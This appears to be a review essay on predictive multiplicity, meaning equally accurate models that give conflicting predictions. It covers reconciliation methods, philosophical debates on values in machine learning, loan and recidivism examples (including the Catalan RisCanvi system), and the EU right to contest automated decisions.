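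Small disagreements between models can still matter when a decision has a cut-off. Forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 count as agreeing, but only one leads to a loan if the cut-off is 0.5. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024) extended the procedure so that the models also have to agree on the best action.

The data requirement can be large. Roth and colleagues show that the number of fresh examples has to grow roughly as 1/(α³ε²), compared with 1/(αε²) for estimating the outcome rate in a single group. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, that is 200,000 examples compared with 500, leaving out constants and logarithms. The researchers still consider the requirement small because it doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. With too few examples, the corrections become noisy. The default rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points among 1,200 people and about 7 among 50.

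### Experiments with reconciliation

In practice the procedure needs far fewer corrections than the bound allows. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it on 4,517 pairs of models from five datasets about people, including COMPAS. It always finished within seven corrections, while the bounds ranged from 344 to 5,256. Conflict on separate test data nearly always fell to zero. But the researchers counted two models as comparable if their squared errors were within 0.05 of each other. That is a wide margin when typical errors are around 0.2, so some pairs were probably not equally accurate.

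Behzad and colleagues also reconciled sets of models, two at a time, and compared the result with other ways of getting a single prediction. Reconciliation had a squared error 0.032 lower than majority voting and 0.012 lower than a model drawn at random. Part of the advantage over voting may come from the measure, because squared error penalises yes-or-no predictions relative to probabilities. On the one dataset where they averaged predictions instead of voting, averaging beat reconciliation by 0.130.

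The order in which models were reconciled affected the outcome. On one dataset, two orders gave squared errors of 0.146 and 0.155. On COMPAS, ambiguity and discrepancy in the reconciled set differed by more than 10 percentage points between some orders. A developer who reconciles many models therefore still has to choose an order arbitrarily, although this may matter less than choosing a model arbitrarily.

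They argue that one good model is enough to make the result good, and prove that after reconciliation a model's squared error is at most 4ε + 3α above its partner's original error. With their own settings, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the bound allows an increase of 0.95, although the largest possible squared error is 1. At those settings, a related guarantee for minority groups applies only to groups that make up at least 97 per cent of the population. However, reconciliation held up better than voting when they replaced some models with random predictors, which supports their claim.

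Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, tested a version of reconciliation alongside two other corrections. For each of four datasets, they trained several kinds of model and kept the 25 models with the lowest squared error on validation data. Their version of reconciliation repeatedly picks the pairs of models that conflict most. In each pair, it corrects the model that does worse where the two conflict, moving its predictions partly towards the actual labels and partly towards the average prediction of all 25 models. It keeps a correction only if the squared error on the validation data falls.

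The second method, local patching, finds the validation examples most similar to a new case. If a model's predictions for those examples are mostly too low or mostly too high, the method adjusts its prediction for the new case. The third, outlier correction, changes labels that the 25 models' average prediction strongly contradicts. This assumes that the models are right and the label is wrong, so if the models are all wrong about a rare kind of person, the method changes the correct labels that would have revealed the error.

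The table shows average percentage changes over ten runs, compared with simply averaging the 25 models. "Conflict" is the share of test cases on which two models' probabilities differ by more than 0.05.

| Dataset | Best single model: accuracy | Reconciliation: accuracy | Reconciliation: conflict | Reconciliation and patching: accuracy | Reconciliation and patching: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
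| Adult (income) | +0.4 | +0.3 | −99.7 | −0.4 | −98.7 |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | +0.4 | −0.7 | −99.8 | −2.3 | −98.5 |
| Folk Mobility (moving house) | −0.1 | +1.0 | −90.5 | −0.1 | −89.3 |
| Folk Travel (commuting time) | +2.6 | +2.6 | −96.1 | −2.3 | −93.9 |

Reconciliation removed nearly all the conflict with little or no loss of accuracy. It wasn't reliably more accurate than the best single model, so its main benefit was agreement. Some of that agreement follows from the design, which pulls the models towards their common average. Averaging and voting left the conflict among the 25 models unchanged because they don't alter the models. However, a company that deploys only the average still gives each person one answer.

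Haghighat and colleagues recommend combining reconciliation with patching, with or without outlier correction, and say that in most settings both combinations are about as accurate as reconciliation alone, or more accurate. But in their results, both were less accurate than reconciliation alone on all four datasets, though the difference was small for the combination with outlier correction.

The case for patching relies on a different measure, the average distance between a prediction and the labels of the 30 most similar validation cases. This measure favours overconfident predictions. If 70 per cent of similar people were rearrested, a prediction of 0.7 has an average distance of 0.42, while a prediction of 1 has 0.30. Majority voting, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, had the best score on all four datasets. Patching's gains on this measure are therefore weak evidence that it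 corrects real bias. The researchers are right, though, that reconciliation cannot correct a bias all the models share.

An alternative that requires less computation is to recalibrate each model separately, adjusting its probabilities to match the frequencies in held-out data. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) tested this on nine credit datasets. Recalibration reduced conflict among the predictions of models whose probabilities had been systematically wrong. When the probabilities were already good and there was little data for the adjustment, recalibration fitted noise and could increase conflict.

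### Choosing by a second criterion

A developer can also accept the tie and choose a model on other grounds. In their position paper, Rudin and colleagues argue that a large set of good models lets users ask for a simple model, a fairer one or a monotonic one without losing accuracy. A credit model is monotonic if, for example, an extra missed payment never improves an applicant's score.

Choosing an equally accurate model with a desired property is possible only if such a model exists. For sparse decision trees, a developer can list all the equally accurate models and check. For a neural network, the developer may have to train for the property and see whether accuracy holds. Whether a model counts as equally accurate also depends on how large a difference the developer tolerates. A model that is one percentage point less accurate will make 1,000 more errors per 100,000 people.

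In *Model Class Selection*, Cecil and Mentch (2025) developed tests for whether a simple class of models can match a complex one. In one version, the developer fits the best model she can from each class on part of the data, then compares the two models' losses example by example on the rest. If the simple model's average loss is significantly higher, she rules out the simple class.

Suppose a linear model makes errors on 21 per cent of 2,000 test cases and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on 20 per cent, with exactly one of them right on 8 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 0.63 points, so the one-point gap is 1.6 standard errors. That is just below the usual one-sided threshold of 1.645, so the linear model remains a candidate. With 10,000 cases and the same error rates, the gap would be 3.5 standard errors and the test would reject the linear model.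 Failing to reject it with 2,000 cases therefore doesn't prove that it is as accurate as the forest, and it could plausibly be up to 2 points worse.

Whether a preferred property is evidence that a model is right depends on the property and on what the developer knows. A small, simple class of models is less likely to fit the data by luck, so a developer has good reason to favour simple models before testing them. Once two models chosen before the test get the same score on a proper holdout set, both have been checked for lucky fits, and this argument no longer favours the simpler one on data from the same source. Simplicity can still be evidence about new kinds of input if the developer has reason to think that the process behind the data is simple in the same terms, as when an engineer knows that a physical quantity depends only on what one sensor measures. Without such knowledge, simplicity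 is a preference, and which model counts as simpler depends on how she describes the inputs, as the example of centimetres and millimetres showed.

Interpretability can help people find evidence about whether a model is right, though it doesn't make the model more likely to be right. For example, the weights (0, 0.5) show that the model ignores the first sensor. An engineer who knows that the second sensor often fails can reject that model without collecting new labels. With an opaque model, she might not discover the reliance on the second sensor until that sensor broke.

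Developers usually want smaller differences between groups for moral or legal reasons, and smaller differences don't make a model more accurate. But a large difference in error rates can be a sign of a factual problem, such as poor data about one group.

A model can also have the smallest measured disparity by luck. Suppose 50 models each have a true error rate 5 points higher for one group than for another, and for any two models, exactly one is right on 8 per cent of cases. If the test set has 500 people from each group, sampling error will spread the measured gaps around a common value with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The smallest of the 50 gaps will then be about 2.2 points on average, so a developer who picks that model will seem to have more than halved the disparity, even though its expected gap on new data is still 5 points.

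## Values, justification and decisions about individuals

When models tie on the holdout score, a developer might pick the one that people can understand or the one with the smallest gap between groups. Some philosophers argue that moral or social values have to play a role in this choice because the evidence doesn't settle it. Larry Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) gives a reason to check first whether the evidence does settle it. Laudan objected that philosophers often show that one kind of evidence or one rule of method is compatible with several theories, then conclude that all evidence and methods together leave the choice open. Deductive logic alone allows endless theories that fit the same observations, but scientists also use other rules, such as preferring theories that have survived severe tests.

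Holdout accuracy is a limited rule of this kind. The two-sensor models have the same accuracy on every holdout set from the original source, but one labelled example from a broken machine is enough to choose between them.

### Whether more evidence can break the tie

Institutions often have to decide about people before such evidence arrives. A bank has to answer a loan applicant within weeks, but it takes years to learn whether she repays, and if the bank refuses her, it never learns whether she would have repaid. Researchers could eventually break a tie between models, but that may come too late to affect her application.

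Better models might reduce the conflict. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, prove that models must converge on the same predictions as they approach the best accuracy the inputs allow, provided no one's outcome has exactly a 50 per cent chance given those inputs. How close to that accuracy models must be before they largely agree depends on how predictable people are. Suppose every applicant has either a 90 or a 10 per cent chance of repaying, given their features. Predicting the less likely outcome for someone raises the chance of error for that person from 10 to 90 per cent. A model within one percentage point of the best possible error rate can do this for at most 1.25 per cent of people, so two such models disagree about at most 2.5 per cent.

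If the chances are 55 and 45 per cent instead, predicting the less likely outcome raises the expected error by only 10 percentage points. Two models within one point of the best can then disagree about 20 per cent of people. Black and colleagues also expect real models to stay far from the limit. Complex models are often more accurate because they can fit finer patterns, but this also makes them more sensitive to random choices in training. Accuracy and disagreement between models can therefore rise together.

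### The argument that algorithms must contain values

Johnson (2024) argues that machine learning algorithms cannot be free of values even in principle. *Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg, 2025) summarizes her argument before replying to it. She reasons that data never determine what to conclude about unseen cases, so every learning algorithm needs further assumptions or standards, such as simplicity or consistency with accepted theories. A defender of value-free science would allow only epistemic standards, which help people reach true conclusions, and would exclude moral and social ones. Johnson denies that anyone can cleanly separate the two kinds.

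Johnson argues that the choice between epistemic standards can have a social basis. In an example she takes from the philosopher Helen Longino, some feminist philosophers of science prefer novel theories to ones that fit accepted theories, because accepted theories have often made gender invisible. People who are satisfied with the status quo have a reason to prefer consistency. Johnson also argues that a standard can carry social assumptions. For example, researchers who tested a sleeping drug kept their analysis simple by treating the male metabolism as typical of everyone, and women ended up taking doses that were too high.

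Ravit Dotan (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorems. Without prior assumptions, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one model over another, so a developer who uses simplicity to choose has to justify it on other grounds. Dotan considers moral and social values natural candidates.

A separate argument, from inductive risk, starts from the consequences of mistakes. Johnson compares a program that detects people to switch on an office light with one that detects them to stop a self-driving car. The car needs a much more reliable detector because of the harm an error would do. Koray Karaca (2021) applies this argument to yes-or-no classifiers. Developers can train them with different penalties for different errors, and he argues that social values enter the model through these penalties.

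The effect is easy to calculate for a loan. Let p be the probability that an applicant repays, and suppose approving a bad loan is c times as costly as refusing a good one. Approval has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c and refusal has an expected cost of p, so the bank should approve if

p > c/(1 + c)

If approving a bad loan and refusing a good one are equally costly, the lender should approve applicants whose probability of repaying is above 0.5. If a bad loan costs four times as much, the threshold rises to 0.8, and an applicant with a 70 per cent chance of repaying is refused instead of approved. The repayment data do not determine this cost ratio, c.

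Error costs can also distinguish between models with equal accuracy. Suppose two models each make 100 errors on 1,000 loan applicants. Model A approves 80 bad loans and refuses 20 good ones, while model B approves 20 bad loans and refuses 80 good ones. If approving a bad loan costs 4 units and refusing a good one costs 1, A's errors cost 340 units and B's cost 160. A developer who calls the models equally good because they are equally accurate has assumed that both kinds of error matter equally.

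### Sterkenburg's reply

Sterkenburg accepts that values influence which problems people tackle with machine learning, which data they collect and whether they put a model into use. But he thinks some arguments that values also play a role in the design of the learning algorithm are too quick. A developer can choose a class of models because she believes it contains accurate ones for her problem. Her belief goes beyond the data, but her reason for relying on it is still epistemic. Because of the problem of induction, she can't give that belief a final epistemic justification. This doesn't show that moral values supply the missing justification, since they don't solve the problem of induction either.

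His main example is the network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They used what they knew about shapes to choose a convolutional design, aiming for better predictions.

The researchers made other choices in the same project for different reasons. They wanted few mistakes, but counting mistakes doesn't give gradient descent a usable slope, so they minimised squared error instead. They also had to choose a range for the random starting weights. Sterkenburg calls such choices "epistemically unforced", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Wendy Parker. Accuracy was part of the motivation, but so was computational convenience, and other options would have been just as defensible. He concludes that putting epistemic reasons into practice inevitably involves some non-epistemic judgments.

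He leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as social and ethical values. If it does, almost all engineering is value-laden and the claim is not very informative. If it doesn't, the digit network shows that engineers can fill gaps in the evidence without consulting their moral views. Random seeds are an even clearer case, because nobody prefers one seed to another on moral grounds. But once a developer knows that different seeds give loans to different people, values bear more directly on the decision to leave the choice of model to a seed.

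The reply weakens the argument from error costs much less. Sterkenburg mentions this argument only briefly and notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest one for values in science. It also doesn't depend on an unclear distinction between epistemic and social standards. Even a developer who knew every applicant's exact probability of repaying would have to choose a threshold.

### What a bank can tell a rejected applicant

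Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan, and she discovers that an equally accurate model would have approved her. The bank can explain why it didn't use a less accurate model, but accuracy gives it no reason to prefer its own model to the other one. Black and colleagues argue that this undermines the usual justification for subjecting her to the decision.

They distinguish arbitrary choices, which people make without thinking or without knowing that they are choosing, from random ones, which people deliberately leave to chance. A housing authority may have good reasons to hold a lottery when many families have equally strong claims to a few homes. A developer who keeps the first model that trains successfully has not deliberately left the choice to chance. The bank could do so by drawing a model at random, but its lottery would still differ from the housing authority's. Two loan applicants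 may have quite different chances of repaying, and the bank would be using a lottery because it doesn't know those chances, not because the applicants have equal claims to the loan.

Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that nobody is entitled to have a company choose one particular model from several equally accurate ones. Kim uses this to defend companies that choose a model to reduce disparities between groups, since a person who would have got a job under another model had no right to that model. The same reasoning also counts against the rejected applicant's complaint, because she had no right to the model that would have approved her. But she may still be entitled to a reason for the choice, and the company can't truthfully say it chose the most accurate model if others were equally accurate.

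A bank can better justify its choice of model by considering criteria besides accuracy. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts lending practices that disproportionately harm protected groups. In 2022, Black and colleagues interpreted the official commentary on the act to mean that a lender takes a legal risk if it passes over an equally accurate model with smaller disparities. They also suggested choosing models that rely on features people can change, so that rejected applicants can improve their chances next time. These reasons explain the choice of model in general, but they may not satisfy a particular applicant, because another model might also reject her but give her an easier path to approval.

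### One refusal or refusals everywhere

According to Black and colleagues, the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary algorithmic decision is not a problem in itself, but becomes one when many institutions use the same algorithm and shut the same person out of opportunities everywhere.

Suppose 70 per cent of the models a pipeline could return would refuse a certain applicant, and she applies to ten banks. If each bank draws its own model independently, the chance that all ten refuse her is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If they all share one model, it is 70 per cent. On average, three banks approve her in both cases, but sharing a model makes her much more likely to get no loan at all.

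Black and colleagues see a benefit in conflict between models, because banks that all maximise accuracy may still end up with different models. But the 3 per cent figure is too optimistic for real markets, because models with the same training data or developer make many of the same errors. Black and colleagues also report that many legal scholars disagree with Creel and Hellman and want legal protection against arbitrary algorithmic decisions even when no single algorithm dominates.

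The disagreement matters most when people can deal with only one institution. A loan applicant can try another bank, but a prisoner can't apply to a second prison service for parole, so a single arbitrary assessment can have the same effect on him as refusals everywhere.

### A lower bound on the chance of error

Freiesleben and colleagues turn the applicant's complaint into a theorem. They call a decision epistemically correct if it is the one the bank would reach by applying its own threshold to the true probability that someone with her features repays. The bank doesn't know that probability, so it relies on a model's estimate. Let v be the share of models the pipeline could return that would approve her. If the bank's model is a random draw from the pipeline, then

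P(the drawn model is wrong about her) ≥ min(v, 1 − v)

The proof has two cases, because either approval or refusal is correct for her. If approval is correct, the share of models that are wrong is 1 − v, the share that refuse her. If refusal is correct, it is v, the share that approve her. The chance of error is therefore at least the smaller of v and 1 − v.

The bank can estimate v by training many models and counting how many approve her. If 30 of 100 do, the estimated bound is 30 per cent. The standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the true bound could plausibly be from 21 to 39 per cent. The estimated bound also tends to be too low, because it always uses the smaller of the approval and rejection counts. If the pipeline is equally likely to produce a model that approves her or one that rejects her, the true bound is 50 per cent, but the average estimate is about 38 per cent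 with ten models and 46 per cent with a hundred.

The bound is easy to misread as the probability that her refusal was a mistake. The table shows the two possibilities when 30 per cent of models approve her.

| Correct decision | Share of random draws that are wrong | Was her refusal wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 70% | Yes |
| Refuse | 30% | No |

In the second row, all the errors come from models that would have approved her, which the bank didn't use. The theorem applies before anyone knows the drawn model's decision. Once the bank's model has refused her, the probability that it was wrong depends on how likely approval was to be correct in the first place, which the theorem doesn't give. The bound also can't exceed 50 per cent, so it can't show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. If all 100 models refuse her, the estimated bound is zero, though they may all be wrong.

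Freiesleben and colleagues count conflicting predictions among the evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The theorem supports reviewing the decision more strongly than reversing it. An argument for reversal based on conflicting predictions needs a further premise, such as a rule that doubtful cases are decided in the applicant's favour.

The result also depends on which models the bank samples. The other models' decisions are less relevant if the bank has good reason to think its own model is better. The bank could also lower the bound by adding 100 models from another architecture that all refuse her, which would cut the approvals to 30 out of 200, or 15 per cent. The sample therefore has to represent choices the bank might have made, and Freiesleben and colleagues say it should be drawn without looking at the applicant's features.

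The theorem takes the threshold as fixed, too. Suppose the models' estimates of her chance of repaying run from 0.76 to 0.84. With a threshold of 0.8, they split and the bound may be large, but with a threshold of 0.75, they all approve her and the bound is zero. If her true probability is also in that range, an error at the 0.8 threshold means at most that the bank treated someone slightly above the threshold as slightly below it, or the reverse. Estimates that ran from 0.3 to 0.95 could give the same split vote and would be much more worrying. An applicant would therefore learn more from the estimates than from the votes.

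### Evidence about the person

Explanations of a single model give a rejected applicant weaker grounds for contesting the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data that rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. If both requests should get the same answer, the tree is wrong about one of them. The explanation doesn't show which, so the refusal may be correct and the approval of the larger loan a mistake.

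She has a stronger case if she can show that the bank used incorrect information about her and that the model would approve her with the correct information. She could also offer evidence that the model never received. For example, a student whom a program flags for cheating can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. This is Laudan's point applied to one person, since the models may give conflicting predictions from the features in the database while other evidence settles that person's case.

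Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that giving an ideal model extra features doesn't increase its wrong decisions on average, where a decision is wrong if it doesn't match what the person would actually do. They state the theorem for any decision threshold, but it fails for some thresholds if all errors count equally. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose chance of repaying is at least 80 per cent, and a group of applicants has an 85 per cent chance. The bank approves them all and is wrong about 15 per cent. New evidence then divides the group into equal halves with chances of 75 and 95 per cent. The bank now refuses the first half and is wrong about 75 per cent of them. It is wrong about 5 per cent of the second half, so its overall error rate rises to 40 per cent.

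The extra evidence still helps if the bank weights errors as its threshold implies, with a bad loan costing four times as much as a refused good one. The average cost then falls from 0.6 to 0.475. So the principle of using all the evidence still holds, but only if the error costs are included.

### Prison releases in Catalonia

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) gives some idea of how often equally accurate models disagree about real people. It examines RisCanvi, which has assessed prisoners in Catalonia since 2009. RisCanvi's scores inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. The system uses 43 features, including a prisoner's education and age at first crime, to predict whether the prisoner will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release.

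The researchers turned the legal definition of reoffending into an algorithm and used it to label 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They trained their models on data from earlier years and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 per cent reoffended. Each new model was a scoring system that adds up whole-number points, and the researchers required that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a score. They then searched for models whose training error was within one percentage point of the best they had found and whose error rates differed little between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Ten runs of the search produced 78 models.

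The models gave very different weights to the features, but two models drawn at random gave the same prediction for 91 per cent of the test group on average, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent of the group. The models could have disagreed much more with the same error rates. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r·(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person, and the total number of disagreements is largest when errors are spread evenly across people. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35 per cent of people, average agreement between pairs could be as low as 54 per cent.

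Most of the conflict concerned people near the boundary between low and high risk. Two models disagreed about 9 per cent of people on average, and all of this disagreement fell on about 30 per cent of the group. For a person in that 30 per cent, two models therefore disagreed about 30 per cent of the time, which corresponds to roughly 18 per cent of models dissenting if the split was the same for each person. The theorem can't be used to derive a bound on error from this figure, because the models came from a targeted search rather than a random sample of what a pipeline might have returned. Singh and Castillo suggest that the restrictions on the models may also have reduced the conflict. Marx and colleagues, who imposed no such restrictions, found much more conflict in the COMPAS data.

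### Giving prisoners the benefit of the doubt

Singh and Castillo propose resolving conflicts by giving each prisoner the lowest score from any model in the pool. They base this on *favor rei*, the legal principle that doubts should be resolved in the defendant's favour. The table compares this policy with the other systems on the 2019 releases. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy among people who reoffended and the accuracy among those who did not.

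| System | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | Reoffenders labelled low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Boosted trees, average of ten | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Single scoring model, average of ten | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

RisCanvi and the lowest-score policy are practically tied on accuracy, but RisCanvi misses most of the people who reoffend. The other three systems are practically tied on balanced accuracy, since the standard error is more than a percentage point. Neither accuracy nor balanced accuracy can establish how to weigh missing people who reoffend against flagging people who don't.

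Compared with a single scoring model, the policy labels about 200 fewer non-reoffenders as high-risk and misses about 77 more reoffenders. It therefore does less harm overall only if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the harm to public safety. They argue that the institution should bear the burden of the uncertainty when a decision is punitive, because prisoners rarely have the information needed to challenge a score.

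The results don't show that the policy needs a pool of models. The training data contained too high a proportion of reoffenders because the researchers could not yet confirm who had stayed out of prison after the more recent releases. Models trained on such data tend to overestimate risk, and taking the lowest score partly corrects this. Raising a single model's threshold would also reduce the number of people it wrongly labels high-risk.

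A larger pool is also more likely to include a model that labels a given prisoner low-risk. If 5 per cent of possible models would do so, a random pool of ten has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a pool of 78 has a 98 per cent chance. Choosing how many models to train therefore also determines how much doubt is enough to help the prisoner. The study tested only predictions, so it is unclear whether prison staff would make better decisions with the new scores.

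### The right to contest a decision in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. Where the law permits such decisions, people generally have the right to express their point of view and contest the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this right means little without evidence. They conclude that people are arguably entitled to see the data about them, try other inputs in the model, submit further information and learn how much the predictions of equally good models differ in their case.

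The last of these has the least direct support in the text. The argument for it relies on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and on Recital 71, which asks companies to use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but don't create binding duties by themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that training many models for comparison would burden companies, and that access to a model could expose trade secrets.

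The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a 2023 case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, which could matter for systems that formally only advise people. Singh and Castillo treat RisCanvi as decision support that complies with Article 22, but they cite reports that prosecutors opposed releases by quoting its high scores after prison staff had lowered them. Freiesleben and colleagues cite no judgment that requires a company to disclose what decisions other models from its pipeline would have produced, or to reverse a decision because those models conflict.
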